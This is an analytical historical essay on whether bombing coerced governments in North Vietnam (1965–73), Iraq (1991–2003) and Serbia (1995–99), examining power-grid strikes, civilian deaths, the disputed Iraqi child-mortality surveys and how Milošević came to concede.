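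American officials supposed that North Vietnam's leaders would not risk their few factories for the sake of the insurgency, because the very poor country had built them at great sacrifice. The bombers would start in the south of North Vietnam and leave the factories standing as something to threaten. By mid-March the campaign consisted of one mission a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*, and after a month without a response American optimism was fading.

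Washington approved the fixed targets in advance. It exempted most targets within 30 miles of Hanoi, within 10 miles of the port of Haiphong and in a strip along the Chinese border. According to the CIA's review of the first year, *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam*, these areas contained almost 80 percent of the country's modern industry and 75 percent of its people. President Johnson also paused the bombing to invite talks, once for five weeks from Christmas 1965. The CIA analysts warned that the limits and the lighter bombing after that pause might persuade Hanoi that the American government was divided. Pape later made the same objection to gradual escalation in general.

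In that first year the United States spent about $470 million on bombs, lost aircraft and flying, more than seven times the $63 million in damage it did. North Vietnam lost 27 percent of its generating capacity and 17 percent of its oil storage, but it had enough spare capacity in both to keep its economy running almost normally.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to destroy the rest of North Vietnam's oil storage. It looked like an ideal target because the country had no oilfields or refineries, nearly all its fuel came by sea through Haiphong, and 13 sites held 97 percent of its storage capacity. The strikes began on 29 June 1966 and reportedly destroyed 70 percent of bulk storage within a month. By September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the strikes had failed. Tankers unloaded offshore into barges, and more fuel arrived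 in drums, which the North Vietnamese scattered around the country. The Pentagon's historians found no evidence of fuel shortages at any point, except possibly local and temporary ones.

In 1967 American bombers put most of North Vietnam's larger power stations out of action, and essential users switched to small diesel generators. There was little industry for the blackouts to stop. At the end of 1965 the target list had included only 24 industrial sites. Of these, 18 were power stations, which mattered as much for lighting streets and pumping water as for running factories.

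The failure of the oil strikes turned Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, against further escalation. Jason, a group of leading scientists who advised the government, also influenced him. In August 1966 the group reported that the bombing had not tangibly affected Hanoi's will to fight. In December 1967 it found "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South, and judged North Vietnam a stronger military power than before the bombing began.

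### A war that needed few trucks

In 1969 the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads of supplies a day from the North. American air strikes in Laos, through which the main supply routes ran, destroyed between 20 and 35 percent of the supplies on the way. Even at the higher rate, North Vietnam could deliver 15 truckloads by sending 23:

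15 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 23

Traffic on the roads under attack used less than 15 percent of their capacity. American commanders in Saigon disagreed with the civilian analysts and argued that North Vietnam could not replace what it lost. But the flow of men and supplies to the South grew during the bombing, which supports the analysts.

By 1968 between 475,000 and 600,000 North Vietnamese civilians were repairing bomb damage, helped by an estimated 40,000 Chinese. They built bypasses around bridges, replaced bridges with fords and ferries, and stored materials beside the roads for quick repairs. North Vietnam could spare so many workers partly because its villages had more than they needed. Most people grew their own rice with hand tools and water buffaloes, and modern industry produced only about 12 percent of national output. Soviet and Chinese aid was worth several times the damage.

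Civilians still suffered badly. A 1969 government study estimated that American air strikes on the North killed about 52,000 civilians. The CIA saw signs that morale was wavering in late 1967 and 1968, but thought people bore hardship better under bombing than after it stopped, when the government struggled to maintain discipline. American analysts were judging morale from outside the country, relying partly on North Vietnamese broadcasts and publications. The trial records from Nazi Germany, which suggest that bombing weakened support for the regime, are much better evidence, but they concern a different society.

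Many critics of the campaign blamed its slow pace, which gave North Vietnam time to adapt. This criticism has some merit for the oil storage sites, which the CIA had urged the government to hit quickly, before the North Vietnamese could take countermeasures. But faster bombing would not have increased the amount of supplies the guerrilla war required. The CIA also recommended mining the harbours, but expected that the railways from China could still carry all the imports.

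Rolling Thunder may have helped bring about negotiations. In 1969 the American national security agencies agreed that Hanoi had accepted talks in 1968 partly because it wanted to end the bombing. North Vietnam made no fundamental concessions at the talks.

### Linebacker and the 1972 offensive

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with regular divisions, tanks and heavy artillery. Such an army uses far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do, so attacks on its supplies could now lower its chance of winning. The invasion went well at first, and the South Vietnamese abandoned the city of Quang Tri on 1 May. The next day Hanoi's negotiators in Paris were confident and unyielding, according to HistoryNet's *How Nixon's Operation Linebacker Countered North Vietnam's All-Out Bid*. On 4 May President Nixon approved the mining of Haiphong, and soon afterwards he approved a new bombing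 campaign, Linebacker.

The mines closed North Vietnam's main port, and in the mid-1960s about two-thirds of the country's imports had come by sea. Laser-guided bombs allowed a few aircraft to destroy bridges that had survived hundreds of attacks during Rolling Thunder. Nixon also had less reason than Johnson to fear Soviet or Chinese intervention. He had visited Beijing in February, and Soviet leaders received him in Moscow in late May even though he had just mined their ally's harbour.

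The offensive stalled over the summer. Pape counts this as successful denial. It is hard to say how much the bombing of the North contributed, since South Vietnamese troops were also holding their ground with heavy American air support. North Vietnam had gained some territory in the South, and its troops were still there.

By October the United States had also reduced its demands, reluctantly accepting that North Vietnamese troops would stay in the South after a ceasefire, as *Operation Linebacker II* (2025) describes. In return, Hanoi dropped its demand for the removal of South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu. Moscow and Beijing were also pressing for a deal, according to HistoryNet. Linebacker therefore coincided with a real concession from Hanoi, but also with an American concession that made it easier for Hanoi to compromise.

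### The terms of October and January

Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and the North Vietnamese negotiator, Le Duc Tho, settled most of the text on 17 October 1972. Two days later Hanoi accepted the American wording of the last two disputed articles, according to a note to the State Department's *Draft Agreement Between the United States and the Democratic Republic of Vietnam*. Thieu then rejected the agreement and asked for 69 changes. Above all, he wanted the North Vietnamese troops to leave the South, where the Americans estimated they numbered between 140,000 and 300,000.

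The four parties to the war signed the final agreement in Paris on 27 January 1973. It differed little from the October draft:

| Issue | October 1972 draft | January 1973 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese troops in the South | Could stay | Could stay |
| Thieu's government | Stayed in office | Stayed in office |
| American forces | Would leave within 60 days, while Hanoi returned its prisoners | Same |
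| Arms for the two sides in the South | One-for-one replacement only | Same |
| Political settlement | A council of reconciliation, described as an "administrative structure" | The same council, without that description |
| Demilitarised zone between North and South | No explicit promise to respect it | Both sides would respect it, but it was not a political border |

The documents in the State Department's *Breakdown of Negotiations, November 1972–December 1972* show that when Kissinger presented Thieu's changes on 20 November, the North Vietnamese leadership decided that the Americans had reopened the whole agreement. Le Duc Tho hardened his own position in reply. On 4 December he offered to return to the October text without changes. Kissinger told Nixon that this was impossible because Thieu could not survive such a humiliation, and because the communists would not expect the United States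 to punish later violations if they saw it back down. The talks broke off on 13 December.

In Linebacker II, from 18 to 29 December, B-52 bombers flew 741 sorties against Hanoi and Haiphong. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, reports that the bombers dropped 20,000 tons of bombs and damaged 80 percent of the electricity grid. By Hanoi's count, the raids killed more than 1,600 civilians. The Americans lost 15 B-52s. North Vietnam agreed to resume the talks, and the negotiators finished the agreement in January.

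### Whom the December bombing moved

Those who credit the bombing with forcing Hanoi back to the table can point out that in early December Kissinger had almost no doubt that North Vietnam was ready for another round of fighting. According to HistoryNet, its leader, Le Duan, believed that Nixon needed an agreement before a new Congress met on 3 January, which gave Hanoi a reason to wait. The bombing greatly increased the damage North Vietnam would suffer by waiting. The final text also left out some demands that Hanoi had added since October, such as tying the release of American prisoners to the release of political prisoners in the South.

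However, Hanoi had added those demands after the Americans tried to change the October agreement, and had already offered to drop them if the Americans went back to the original text. In October Le Duc Tho had told Kissinger that some wording could change but the substance could not, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows. The January changes mostly stayed within that limit. Hanoi had also made a partial concession on the demilitarised zone in November, before the bombing. History News Network's *After 50 Years, the Truth About the Vietnam Peace Agreement Remains Elusive* likewise stresses that the October text was an officially approved final draft. The remark "We bombed the North Vietnamese into accepting our concessions" makes the point more bluntly; ADST attributes it to Kissinger, and others to his aide John Negroponte.

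Thieu changed his position more than Hanoi did. In October he refused to let the North Vietnamese troops stay, and in January he gave in. The bombing may have reassured him that the United States would enforce the agreement. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *North Vietnam 1965-72* claims that this was its secret purpose. Kissinger's worries about Thieu's survival and about policing the agreement give that claim some support, but Nixon's instructions in early December present the bombing as the response if Hanoi let the talks fail. Brown, in *Negotiations, 1964–73*, thinks Nixon wanted both to make Hanoi accept the revised terms and to show the rest of the world his resolve.

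Nixon also pressured his ally directly. In November he warned Saigon that Congress would not keep paying for the war and that South Vietnam would be on its own if it refused the agreement. In January he threatened to sign without Thieu. That threat probably mattered more than the B-52 raids to a government that depended on American money and weapons.

The bombing probably did bring Hanoi back to the talks sooner, but it improved the terms very little. In Pape's framework, the United States was by then threatening almost none of what Hanoi hoped to gain by resisting, because North Vietnam could accept the agreement without giving up its hope of ruling the South.

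### What Hanoi kept

North Vietnam did not withdraw its troops from the South or recognise the line dividing the country as a permanent border. It returned the American prisoners, and the last American combat troops left in March 1973. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its volume on the negotiations, fighting continued almost unabated after the ceasefire. Some historians believe that Nixon and Kissinger had privately settled for an agreement that would keep Thieu in power for a few years, in which case they roughly achieved their aim.

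Congress cut off funds for American bombing in Indochina from August 1973. In the spring of 1975 North Vietnam launched another conventional invasion, with tanks and artillery as in 1972. This time no American bombers attacked its supply lines, and its army took Saigon on 30 April.

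## Iraq's power grid and its rulers, 1991–2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations responded with economic sanctions. In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq and its army. American bombers blacked out most of central and southern Iraq within days, whereas they had taken more than two years to put most of North Vietnam's larger power stations out of action. The bombing lasted 43 days, and during the last four a ground offensive drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, stayed in power for another twelve years.

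### The five rings

Colonel John Warden of the US Air Force, who helped draft the first plan for the air campaign, pictured an enemy state as five concentric rings. *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (Riggins, 1995) lists them as leadership, organic essentials, infrastructure, population and fielded forces. "Organic essentials" are what a state needs to keep going, such as electricity and oil, while infrastructure is mostly transport. Leadership is at the centre because it directs everything else. The army is the outermost ring, but aircraft can fly over it and attack the centre first.

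Warden wanted to attack key points in several rings simultaneously, which he called parallel warfare. At Schweinfurt in 1943, a pause in the raids gave the Germans time to recover. If a hundred key points fail in one night, repair crews and spare parts run short everywhere at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* reports that coalition aircraft hit more than 50 targets in the first 90 minutes of the war and more than 150 in the first day. Warden believed that precise attacks on this scale could paralyse a state without destroying it.

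This theory adds a ruler at the centre of the "industrial web" of the 1930s, and it has the same weakness, which is that the target can find substitutes for what is destroyed. It also mixes two aims, incapacitation and coercion. The coalition wanted to paralyse Iraq, but it also wanted Iraq to leave Kuwait, which required someone in Baghdad to order the withdrawal.

### Blacking out Iraq

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an independent study that the air force commissioned, planners attacked Iraq's electricity because they hoped that forcing the country onto backup generators would hamper its leaders, telephone exchanges, air defences and chemical weapons plants. Some also hoped to weaken Saddam's hold on the public by showing that he could not keep the lights on in Baghdad. Colleagues who had travelled in the region doubted that a blackout would much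 affect morale in a country where people still ploughed fields by hand. In a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, one officer defended attacking systems that civilians rely on by saying that "ultimately the people have some control over what goes on in their country", although people living under Saddam had little such control.

Iraq had about 25 major power stations with a total capacity of 9,500 megawatts. Demand had never exceeded 5,160 megawatts, so at least 46 percent of that capacity was spare. But a grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and most grids shut down to prevent damage if they suddenly lose more than two major stations. American analysts suggested after the war that hitting three large stations at once would probably have been enough to shut down Iraq's grid.

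The coalition hit 11 power stations in the first two days and about 18 in the whole war, along with nine transformer stations. Tomahawk cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft attacked precisely, mostly in the first few days, while B-52s and other aircraft dropped unguided bombs. Human Rights Watch counts 7,400 tons of precision weapons among the 84,200 tons dropped in the whole air campaign, or 9 percent. Some engineers shut their stations down before the damage forced them to. The manager at Nasiriyah, a large plant in the south, disconnected it on 19 January.

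The survey estimates that the attacks damaged or cut off almost 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity. The rest was in small plants that could probably serve only their own areas. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith 1994) puts the remaining capacity at less than 300 megawatts, about 3 percent of the prewar total. The Americans used 215 sorties for these attacks, around 1 percent of all the sorties they flew.

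The air campaign's planners had meant to do less lasting damage by hitting transformers and control buildings, which Iraq could repair quickly after the war, and sparing the generators. But the memo explaining this policy did not reach every unit until early February, and American targeting officers had learned to prefer generator halls because they are large. Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016) cites a Harvard team's estimate that the war damaged 17 of 20 power stations, 11 of them beyond use. Four months after the fighting, output was still only 20 to 25 percent of the pre-war level.

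Recovery went faster than outsiders had predicted. They had expected the main Baghdad power station to take two years to repair, but by mid-1992 it was reportedly working at 90 percent of its old capacity, and the capital got through a very hot summer without a blackout. Saddam's government gave Baghdad priority in reconstruction, so provincial towns probably fared worse.

### Generators for the rulers, dirty water for everyone else

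The blackout had little effect on the Iraqi army in Kuwait. Most of its units were in static positions, with backup power and enough diesel for weeks or months of fighting.

Griffith, an American airman shot down on 19 January, saw how the authorities coped during his six weeks as a prisoner, mostly in Baghdad. Most places he was taken to had no electricity, but the military intelligence building had lighting, heating, ventilation and a working kitchen. At an intelligence service headquarters, guards took him down to his cell in a lift. Another prisoner, the television reporter Bob Simon, recalled that the power was off in the prisons where he was held, including the intelligence service's headquarters. Griffith mentions that the guards turned on a generator as needed, which may explain the difference.

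The blackout is more likely to have had a military effect on air defence. The historian Richard Davis, quoted by the Danish Peace Academy, writes that planners expected the uneven output of generators to upset sensitive computers. The Pentagon claimed that losing power helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks. But the U.S. Air Force survey found no hard evidence that the blackout had hampered Iraq's leaders or changed popular attitudes towards them. The investigators had no access to Iraqi records, so they could have missed evidence.

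After reviewing attacks on electricity from Germany to Iraq, Griffith concluded that they make sense only to slow arms production in a long war against a country without outside help. A six-week war is too short for lost production to matter. A related criticism in War on the Rocks is that Warden's rings encouraged the air force to look for one decisive blow and neglect long campaigns against an army's supplies, which have a better record.

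Civilians had few generators. A United Nations team that visited in March 1991 called conditions "near apocalyptic". Water purification and sewage plants had stopped for lack of power, and sewage got into the drinking water. Hospitals lost electricity too. By May the Harvard team had reported sharp increases in cholera, typhoid, gastroenteritis and malnutrition among children.

### Deaths in 1991

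Greenpeace estimated that coalition bombs killed 2,278 Iraqi civilians. Many more seem to have died after the fighting. William Arkin, a Greenpeace researcher, estimated that 70,000 to 90,000 more civilians than normal died between April and December 1991, mainly because there was no electricity to purify water and treat sewage. But those months also followed two failed revolts and mass flight, and sanctions were already restricting food and medicine.

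In late 1991 the International Study Team surveyed households across Iraq about births and child deaths. It estimated that deaths before the age of five rose from 43 per 1,000 children in the years before the war to 128 per 1,000 in the first eight months of 1991, an excess of 46,900 deaths. The rate rose most in the Kurdish north, which suggests that the fighting and flight there mattered more than the blackout. Many of the reported deaths had no date, so the team may have placed some in the wrong period.

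*A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* (Li, Flaxman and colleagues, 2016) estimates adult deaths from a 2011 survey that asked people what had happened to their brothers and sisters. It puts deaths from war injuries at 11,187 over the six months of the Gulf War and 25,036 in the eight months after it, both with wide margins of error. It presumes that the later deaths came mostly from earlier wounds, but the suppression of the revolts is at least as likely an explanation. Respondents blamed the Iraqi army and police for 28 of the 63 violent deaths they reported for 1990 and 1991, and coalition forces for 19.

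### The rigged survey

Sanctions lasted until 2003 and limited Iraq's oil exports, which had paid for its imports of food and medicine. The Iraqi health ministry later estimated that health funding fell by 90 percent during the 1990s, according to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. Many people came to believe that the sanctions had killed half a million children.

Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace this belief to a small 1995 survey in Baghdad, for which the government supplied the field staff. The survey appeared to show child mortality rising from 33 per 1,000 to about 245, which two researchers extrapolated to 567,000 deaths. When interviewers went back with foreign supervisors in 1996 and 1997, mothers did not confirm many of the deaths. Some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths,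 but few people noticed the correction.

Unicef, the United Nations children's agency, ran the best-known survey in 1999 with Saddam's government, which again supplied the interviewers in the centre and south of the country. The survey covered 24,000 households there, and an independent panel found nothing wrong with it. Child mortality had apparently risen from 56 per 1,000 in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths if the improvement of the 1980s had continued. Opponents of the 2003 invasion cited the results. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, also cited them, as evidence that removing Saddam had saved children.

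Three large surveys after the invasion, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, found that child mortality rose only slightly in 1991 and was around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government had rigged the 1999 figures to get the sanctions lifted. They infer this from the mismatch between those figures and the later surveys, and do not know whether the figures were falsified during the interviews or when staff entered the data.

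Mothers may also have left some deaths out of the later surveys. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and had every household interviewed again, but the death rates were still surprisingly low. Three surveys would be unlikely to miss most of an enormous rise in the same way. The campaign group GICJ's reply, *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, objects that Iraqis were holding funeral processions for children almost daily. Nobody disputes that children were dying, but the funerals don't show that the death rate had more than doubled.

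Even with this correction, the sanctions may still have done harm, because child mortality might have fallen without them, as it did in neighbouring countries. Iraq had, however, started to fall behind those countries in the early 1980s, during its war with Iran. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality* finds that sanctions in general raise death rates about as much as armed conflict does. For Iraq, *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 excess child deaths between 1991 and 1998, and another of no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. The later surveys fit the second estimate much better.

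None of these totals fully separates deaths caused by the bombing from deaths caused by sanctions. The bombing is the more likely cause of deaths from dirty water in the spring and summer of 1991, while deaths later in the decade have more to do with sanctions and the government's own choices. The oil-for-food programme did not improve supplies much until 1998, partly because Saddam's government was slow to agree to terms. The two causes also worked together, since sanctions made it harder to repair the bomb damage. The air planners' plan for limiting harm to civilians relied on the coalition helping to restore the power after Saddam fell. They assumed he would fall soon after his defeat, but the bombing did not bring about a change of government.

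### Revolt, rations and loyal troops

In March 1991 Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north rose against Saddam, and reporters heard ordinary Iraqis criticise him openly for the first time in years. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the war as a whole had temporarily loosened his control. But nobody had revolted during the weeks of bombing. The southern uprising began in Basra as beaten soldiers came home from Kuwait, so the army's defeat explains the revolt better than the blackout does.

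Saddam still had the troops to put down the uprising. He had kept the Republican Guard, his best-equipped and most reliable force, behind the conscripts at the front, and much of it escaped the coalition's ground attack. The ceasefire also allowed Iraq to fly helicopters, which it used against the rebels. Saddam crushed the revolt in the south but later withdrew his army from three northern provinces, giving up territory to keep power.

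Several security services, many of them run by Saddam's relatives, watched the army, the public and one another. In 1996 they broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. Organising any opposition was extremely risky, as it had been in Nazi Germany.

Sanctions also gave the government a new hold over the population. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, and the authorities quickly set up household rationing when the sanctions began. The rations probably kept many people alive, but almost every family was now registered with the state and depended on it for basic food, which officials could withhold. Party members got priority for scarce goods, and the regime became better at smuggling, so those who could have changed the policy mostly avoided the shortages.

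Sanctions and inspections had some success as coercion. The UN had made lifting the sanctions conditional on disarmament, and American inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. But Iraq had done so secretly and without verification, so it got little credit.

### Aiming at the ruler

American aircraft had tried to hit a ruler before. On 15 April 1986, after a bombing at a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, they attacked targets in Libya, including the Tripoli compound of its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who survived. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and a court later convicted a Libyan agent. Gaddafi ruled until 2011, when rebels with NATO air support overthrew him.

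In 1991 President George H. W. Bush did not want Saddam's death to be an objective, and the planners knew that Saddam moved constantly, sometimes in the middle of the night. They still attacked places where he might be. On the first night, which was probably their best chance of hitting him, they attacked only the more likely locations, usually with one precision weapon each.

On 13 February two bombs hit the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which the Americans believed was a command post. Families were using it as a shelter at night. Iraqi sources said that 200 to 300 civilians died, including more than 100 children. The American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, then began reviewing every target in central Baghdad himself, and attacks on leadership targets fell sharply for about a week.

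The coalition also tried to cut off Saddam's communications. Iraq's telephone cables, fibre-optic lines and radio relays backed one another up, and the number of communications targets grew from 56 to nearly 150 as planners looked for the remaining links. After nearly 850 strikes on leaders and communications, the survey judged that the regime was neither paralysed nor broken. Saddam kept making radio speeches, and on 25 February, the day after the ground attack began, he was apparently still able to order his army out of Kuwait, an order that might never have arrived if the coalition had isolated him completely.

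On 22 February 1991, before the ground attack, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw from Kuwait within three weeks, but the United States rejected the terms. Pape counts Iraq's acceptance as successful coercion and credits the bombing of its army in Kuwait rather than the attacks on Baghdad.

The 2003 invasion opened with another attempt to kill Saddam, at a farm near Baghdad where informants had placed him, but he was not there. On 7 April a bomber hit a house in Baghdad's Mansour district after another tip, killing civilians but not Saddam. The invaders mostly left the power stations alone. Before the war, the Washington Institute had reported that American planners now thought attacks on the grid disrupted civilians more than the Iraqi military.

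None of these attempts killed Saddam, so they are evidence of how hard he was to find, not of what his death would have done. Later attacks on leaders succeeded, including the killing of Iran's leaders and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2026. Iraq's regime fell only when ground troops invaded, taking Baghdad within three weeks. Saddam stayed in hiding until American soldiers caught him in December 2003, and the insurgency against the occupation grew worse after his capture.

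## Why Milošević gave way in Bosnia and Kosovo, 1995–1999

NATO bombed Serb forces in 1995 and again in 1999, and both times Serb leaders accepted most of its demands before any NATO army invaded. Slobodan Milošević negotiated the first settlement as president of Serbia. By the second he was president of Yugoslavia, which had shrunk to Serbia and Montenegro. The American general who ran the 1999 air campaign called it a victory for air power, and the military historian John Keegan, until then a sceptic, admitted he had changed his mind.

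### Bosnia, 1995

When Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992, Bosnian Serb forces seized about 70 percent of Bosnia with Serbia's help. In July 1995 they captured Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. On 28 August a mortar shell killed 43 people at a market in Sarajevo, the besieged capital. Two days later NATO began Operation Deliberate Force.

The bombing lasted from 30 August to 14 September, with a four-day pause. Aircraft flew about 3,500 sorties and used just over 1,000 bombs and missiles, mainly against air defences, ammunition depots, command posts, communications and bridges. NATO wanted the Bosnian Serbs to pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo and stop attacking the towns under UN protection. Their commander, General Ratko Mladić, left the guns in place during the pause, but after another nine days of bombing he agreed to withdraw them.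 The bombing was probably a major reason for this limited concession.

It is harder to say how much the bombing contributed to the peace agreement reached at Dayton, Ohio, in November. The Croatian army had retaken western Slavonia in May and the Krajina in August, two regions that rebel Serbs had held since 1991. Serbia did not send its army to help them, and well over 100,000 Serbs fled. In September Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced through western Bosnia, and by the ceasefire in October the Bosnian Serbs held only about half the country. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, argue that the air strikes did limited damage alone but had a large effect combined with these offensives. The loss of communications and depots made it harder for the Serbs to move troops where they needed them.

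The defeats on the ground also reduced what the Bosnian Serbs would lose by settling. In 1994 they had rejected a plan that would have left them 49 percent of Bosnia, because accepting it meant giving up about 21 percent of the country. Dayton gave them the same 49 percent, but by then they had lost nearly all of that 21 percent in battle. They also got their own republic within Bosnia, with its own government and army.

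Milošević had different reasons for settling, since nobody was bombing Serbia. He wanted the UN to lift the sanctions it had imposed on Yugoslavia in May 1992. He had urged the Bosnian Serbs to accept the 1994 plan, and when they refused, he announced that he was closing the border to them. On 29 August 1995, the day before the bombing began, the Bosnian Serb leaders signed a document that gave him the final say in peace talks. They may have expected air strikes after the market shelling, but they had also just seen Serbia abandon the Krajina. At Dayton he gave up the Serb-held districts of Sarajevo over the objections of the Bosnian Serb delegates, and the UN suspended the sanctions the day after the parties initialled the agreement.

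Sanctions therefore seem to best explain why Milošević wanted a settlement, while military defeat and dependence on Serbia explain why the Bosnian Serbs had to let him make one. The bombing added to the defeat. Byman and Waxman suspect that many Western policymakers gave the bombing more credit than this, and so expected Milošević to back down quickly over Kosovo.

### Why he refused at Rambouillet

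Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority. In 1998 Serb forces fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla group seeking independence, drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians from their homes. After Serb forces killed 45 Albanians on 15 January 1999, Western governments and Russia summoned both sides to talks at Rambouillet in France. NATO warned that it would bomb Yugoslavia if the Albanians signed an agreement and Milošević did not.

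In *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001), a study for the US Air Force, Hosmer argues that Milošević judged every option by how it would affect his hold on power. He had made his name in 1987 by defending Kosovo's Serbs, and in 1989 he abolished the province's autonomy. Because most Albanians boycotted elections, his party could stuff ballot boxes in Kosovo and win more than 20 seats in the Serbian parliament. The public also opposed a deal, and the share of Serbs against NATO troops in Kosovo rose from about 78 percent in February to more than 91 percent in March.

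Milošević also thought he could outlast NATO. He expected the bombing to be light, Russia to support him, and Western publics to turn against the war once pilots and civilians died. Hosmer thinks he also meant to use the expulsion of the Albanians as leverage, by making the bombing seem to worsen the crisis it was supposed to stop. Some of his advisers told him air strikes would be better for him than foreign troops in Kosovo.

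### Seventy-eight days

The bombing began on 24 March 1999. Many allied leaders expected Milošević to settle within days, but Serbs held rallies in his support, and his forces in Kosovo stepped up the expulsions. Brookings' *Winning Ugly* estimates that those forces killed up to 10,000 people, mostly civilians, and drove some 800,000 out of the province. By the time NATO's leaders met in Washington on 23–25 April, most Kosovo Albanians had already lost their homes. NATO had started the bombing to protect them, and it failed to do so, even if it later forced Milošević to withdraw.

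From 29 March, NATO attacked a wider range of targets, including bridges, oil refineries, factories, television transmitters and the headquarters of Milošević's party. According to Yugoslav government figures that Byman and Waxman cite, the bombing damaged or destroyed 36 factories, 24 bridges and 12 railway stations.

NATO first attacked the power grid on the night of 2 May, when American F-117s dropped canisters that scattered fine graphite-coated fibres over switchyards and transformer stations. The conductive fibres short-circuited exposed equipment, and about 70 percent of Serbia lost power. They did little lasting damage, and engineers restored most of the supply within about a day by cleaning the equipment. NATO used the fibres again a few days later. In late May it switched to explosive bombs, whose damage took much longer to repair, and by 24 May it had disabled the national grid.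 The power cuts also stopped water pumps.

NATO aimed much of the campaign at the armed forces, with far less effect. Its aircraft flew about 38,000 sorties, more than ten times as many as in Bosnia, and around 30 percent of them were against Serb forces. The Yugoslav army dispersed its troops, hid its tanks and used decoys. In September 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, released figures suggesting that the strikes had hit roughly a third of the army's weapons and vehicles in Kosovo. Others dispute how many of these hits were real. Hosmer calculates that even if every hit had destroyed its target, the army would have lost only a small share of its total armour and artillery. Expelling villagers did not require many tanks, so the losses did not defeat Milošević's strategy.

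### What each side conceded

On 2 June Viktor Chernomyrdin, Russia's envoy, and Martti Ahtisaari, the president of Finland, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milošević accepted them the next day. NATO stopped bombing on 10 June, after military officers had agreed on the details of the Serb withdrawal.

| Issue | Rambouillet, early 1999 | Settlement of June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Serb forces in Kosovo | Up to 2,500 border troops and 75 border police could stay | All had to leave |
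| Foreign troops | A NATO-led force, expected to number about 38,000 | A NATO-led force under a UN mandate |
| NATO's rights elsewhere in Yugoslavia | Free movement and use of facilities | None |
| Kosovo's future | A meeting after three years, with "the will of the people" as one consideration | No date and no mention of a vote |
| Civilian administration | Under a European security organisation, the OSCE | Under the United Nations |

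Milošević gave up more on the ground than Rambouillet had required, because he lost even the small border force it would have let him keep. In return he got terms he could present at home as a success, since the UN had reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over Kosovo.

NATO's most visible concession was to give up its rights in the rest of Yugoslavia. Milošević could probably have had this concession in February without being bombed. Western officials told Hosmer that they would readily have softened the clause granting these rights if the Serbs had been willing to negotiate. Hosmer also found that the Serb delegates did not name the clause as a main objection at the time. His evidence is against the argument, made by some critics of the war, that these rights were the real reason for the Serb refusal.

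The change on Kosovo's future mattered more. At Rambouillet the Albanians had received a draft letter in which the United States confirmed their right to a referendum, and they would certainly have voted for independence. The June terms left Kosovo's status open, but with NATO troops in the province and the Serb army gone, Belgrade had little prospect of governing it again. The better terms may have made it easier for Milošević to accept defeat, but the improvement was too small to explain why he gave way in June after refusing in March.

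### The lights and the factories

Hosmer argues that Milošević gave way because he feared the bombing still to come. Milošević himself said that NATO would have bombed much more heavily and killed many more people if Serbia had rejected terms that even Russia supported. Other Serb officials likewise said they expected NATO to destroy the remaining bridges, power stations, telephone exchanges and factories. A long power cut would have been especially dangerous in winter, because it would have threatened water, sewage and the heating in 75 percent of Serbian homes.

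After about a month of bombing, the public mood had also changed from defiance to exhaustion and worry about daily survival. Families in several towns that had usually voted for Milošević protested against sending soldiers to Kosovo. Opposition politicians began to call for a settlement, and some of Milošević's associates were losing their factories. When he finally conceded, not even the radical nationalists demonstrated. Hosmer concludes that the bombing had made it politically safe for Milošević to make concessions that might have driven him from office in March.

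This resembles what Douhet and Trenchard had predicted, except that the public did not panic or revolt. Public weariness made it politically possible for Milošević to settle and perhaps gave him a reason to worry about the next winter, but it did not force him to act in June. If Hosmer is right, Kosovo is a strong exception to Pape's rule that conventional punishment rarely works, because Milošević gave in while his army could still hold the province.

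The main difficulty is that Hosmer had no internal Serb records and relied heavily on public statements. After surrendering Kosovo, Milošević had good reason to say that he did it to save his people from annihilation, because that sounded better than admitting that he feared an invasion or had misjudged the Russians. The polls and protests are more reliable evidence that the public mood had changed, but they can't show how much the change influenced Milošević.

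Hosmer also found that NATO's commanders and Serb leaders had very different views of how freely NATO could bomb. The commanders felt hampered because allied governments vetted sensitive targets and tightened the rules after mistakes, such as when an American aircraft hit a refugee convoy in April. Serb leaders thought NATO was already bombing civilians on purpose and would soon stop holding back. Hosmer suggests that they might have held out longer if they had known how restricted the commanders felt, so the threat that worked best may have been one that NATO could not easily have carried out.

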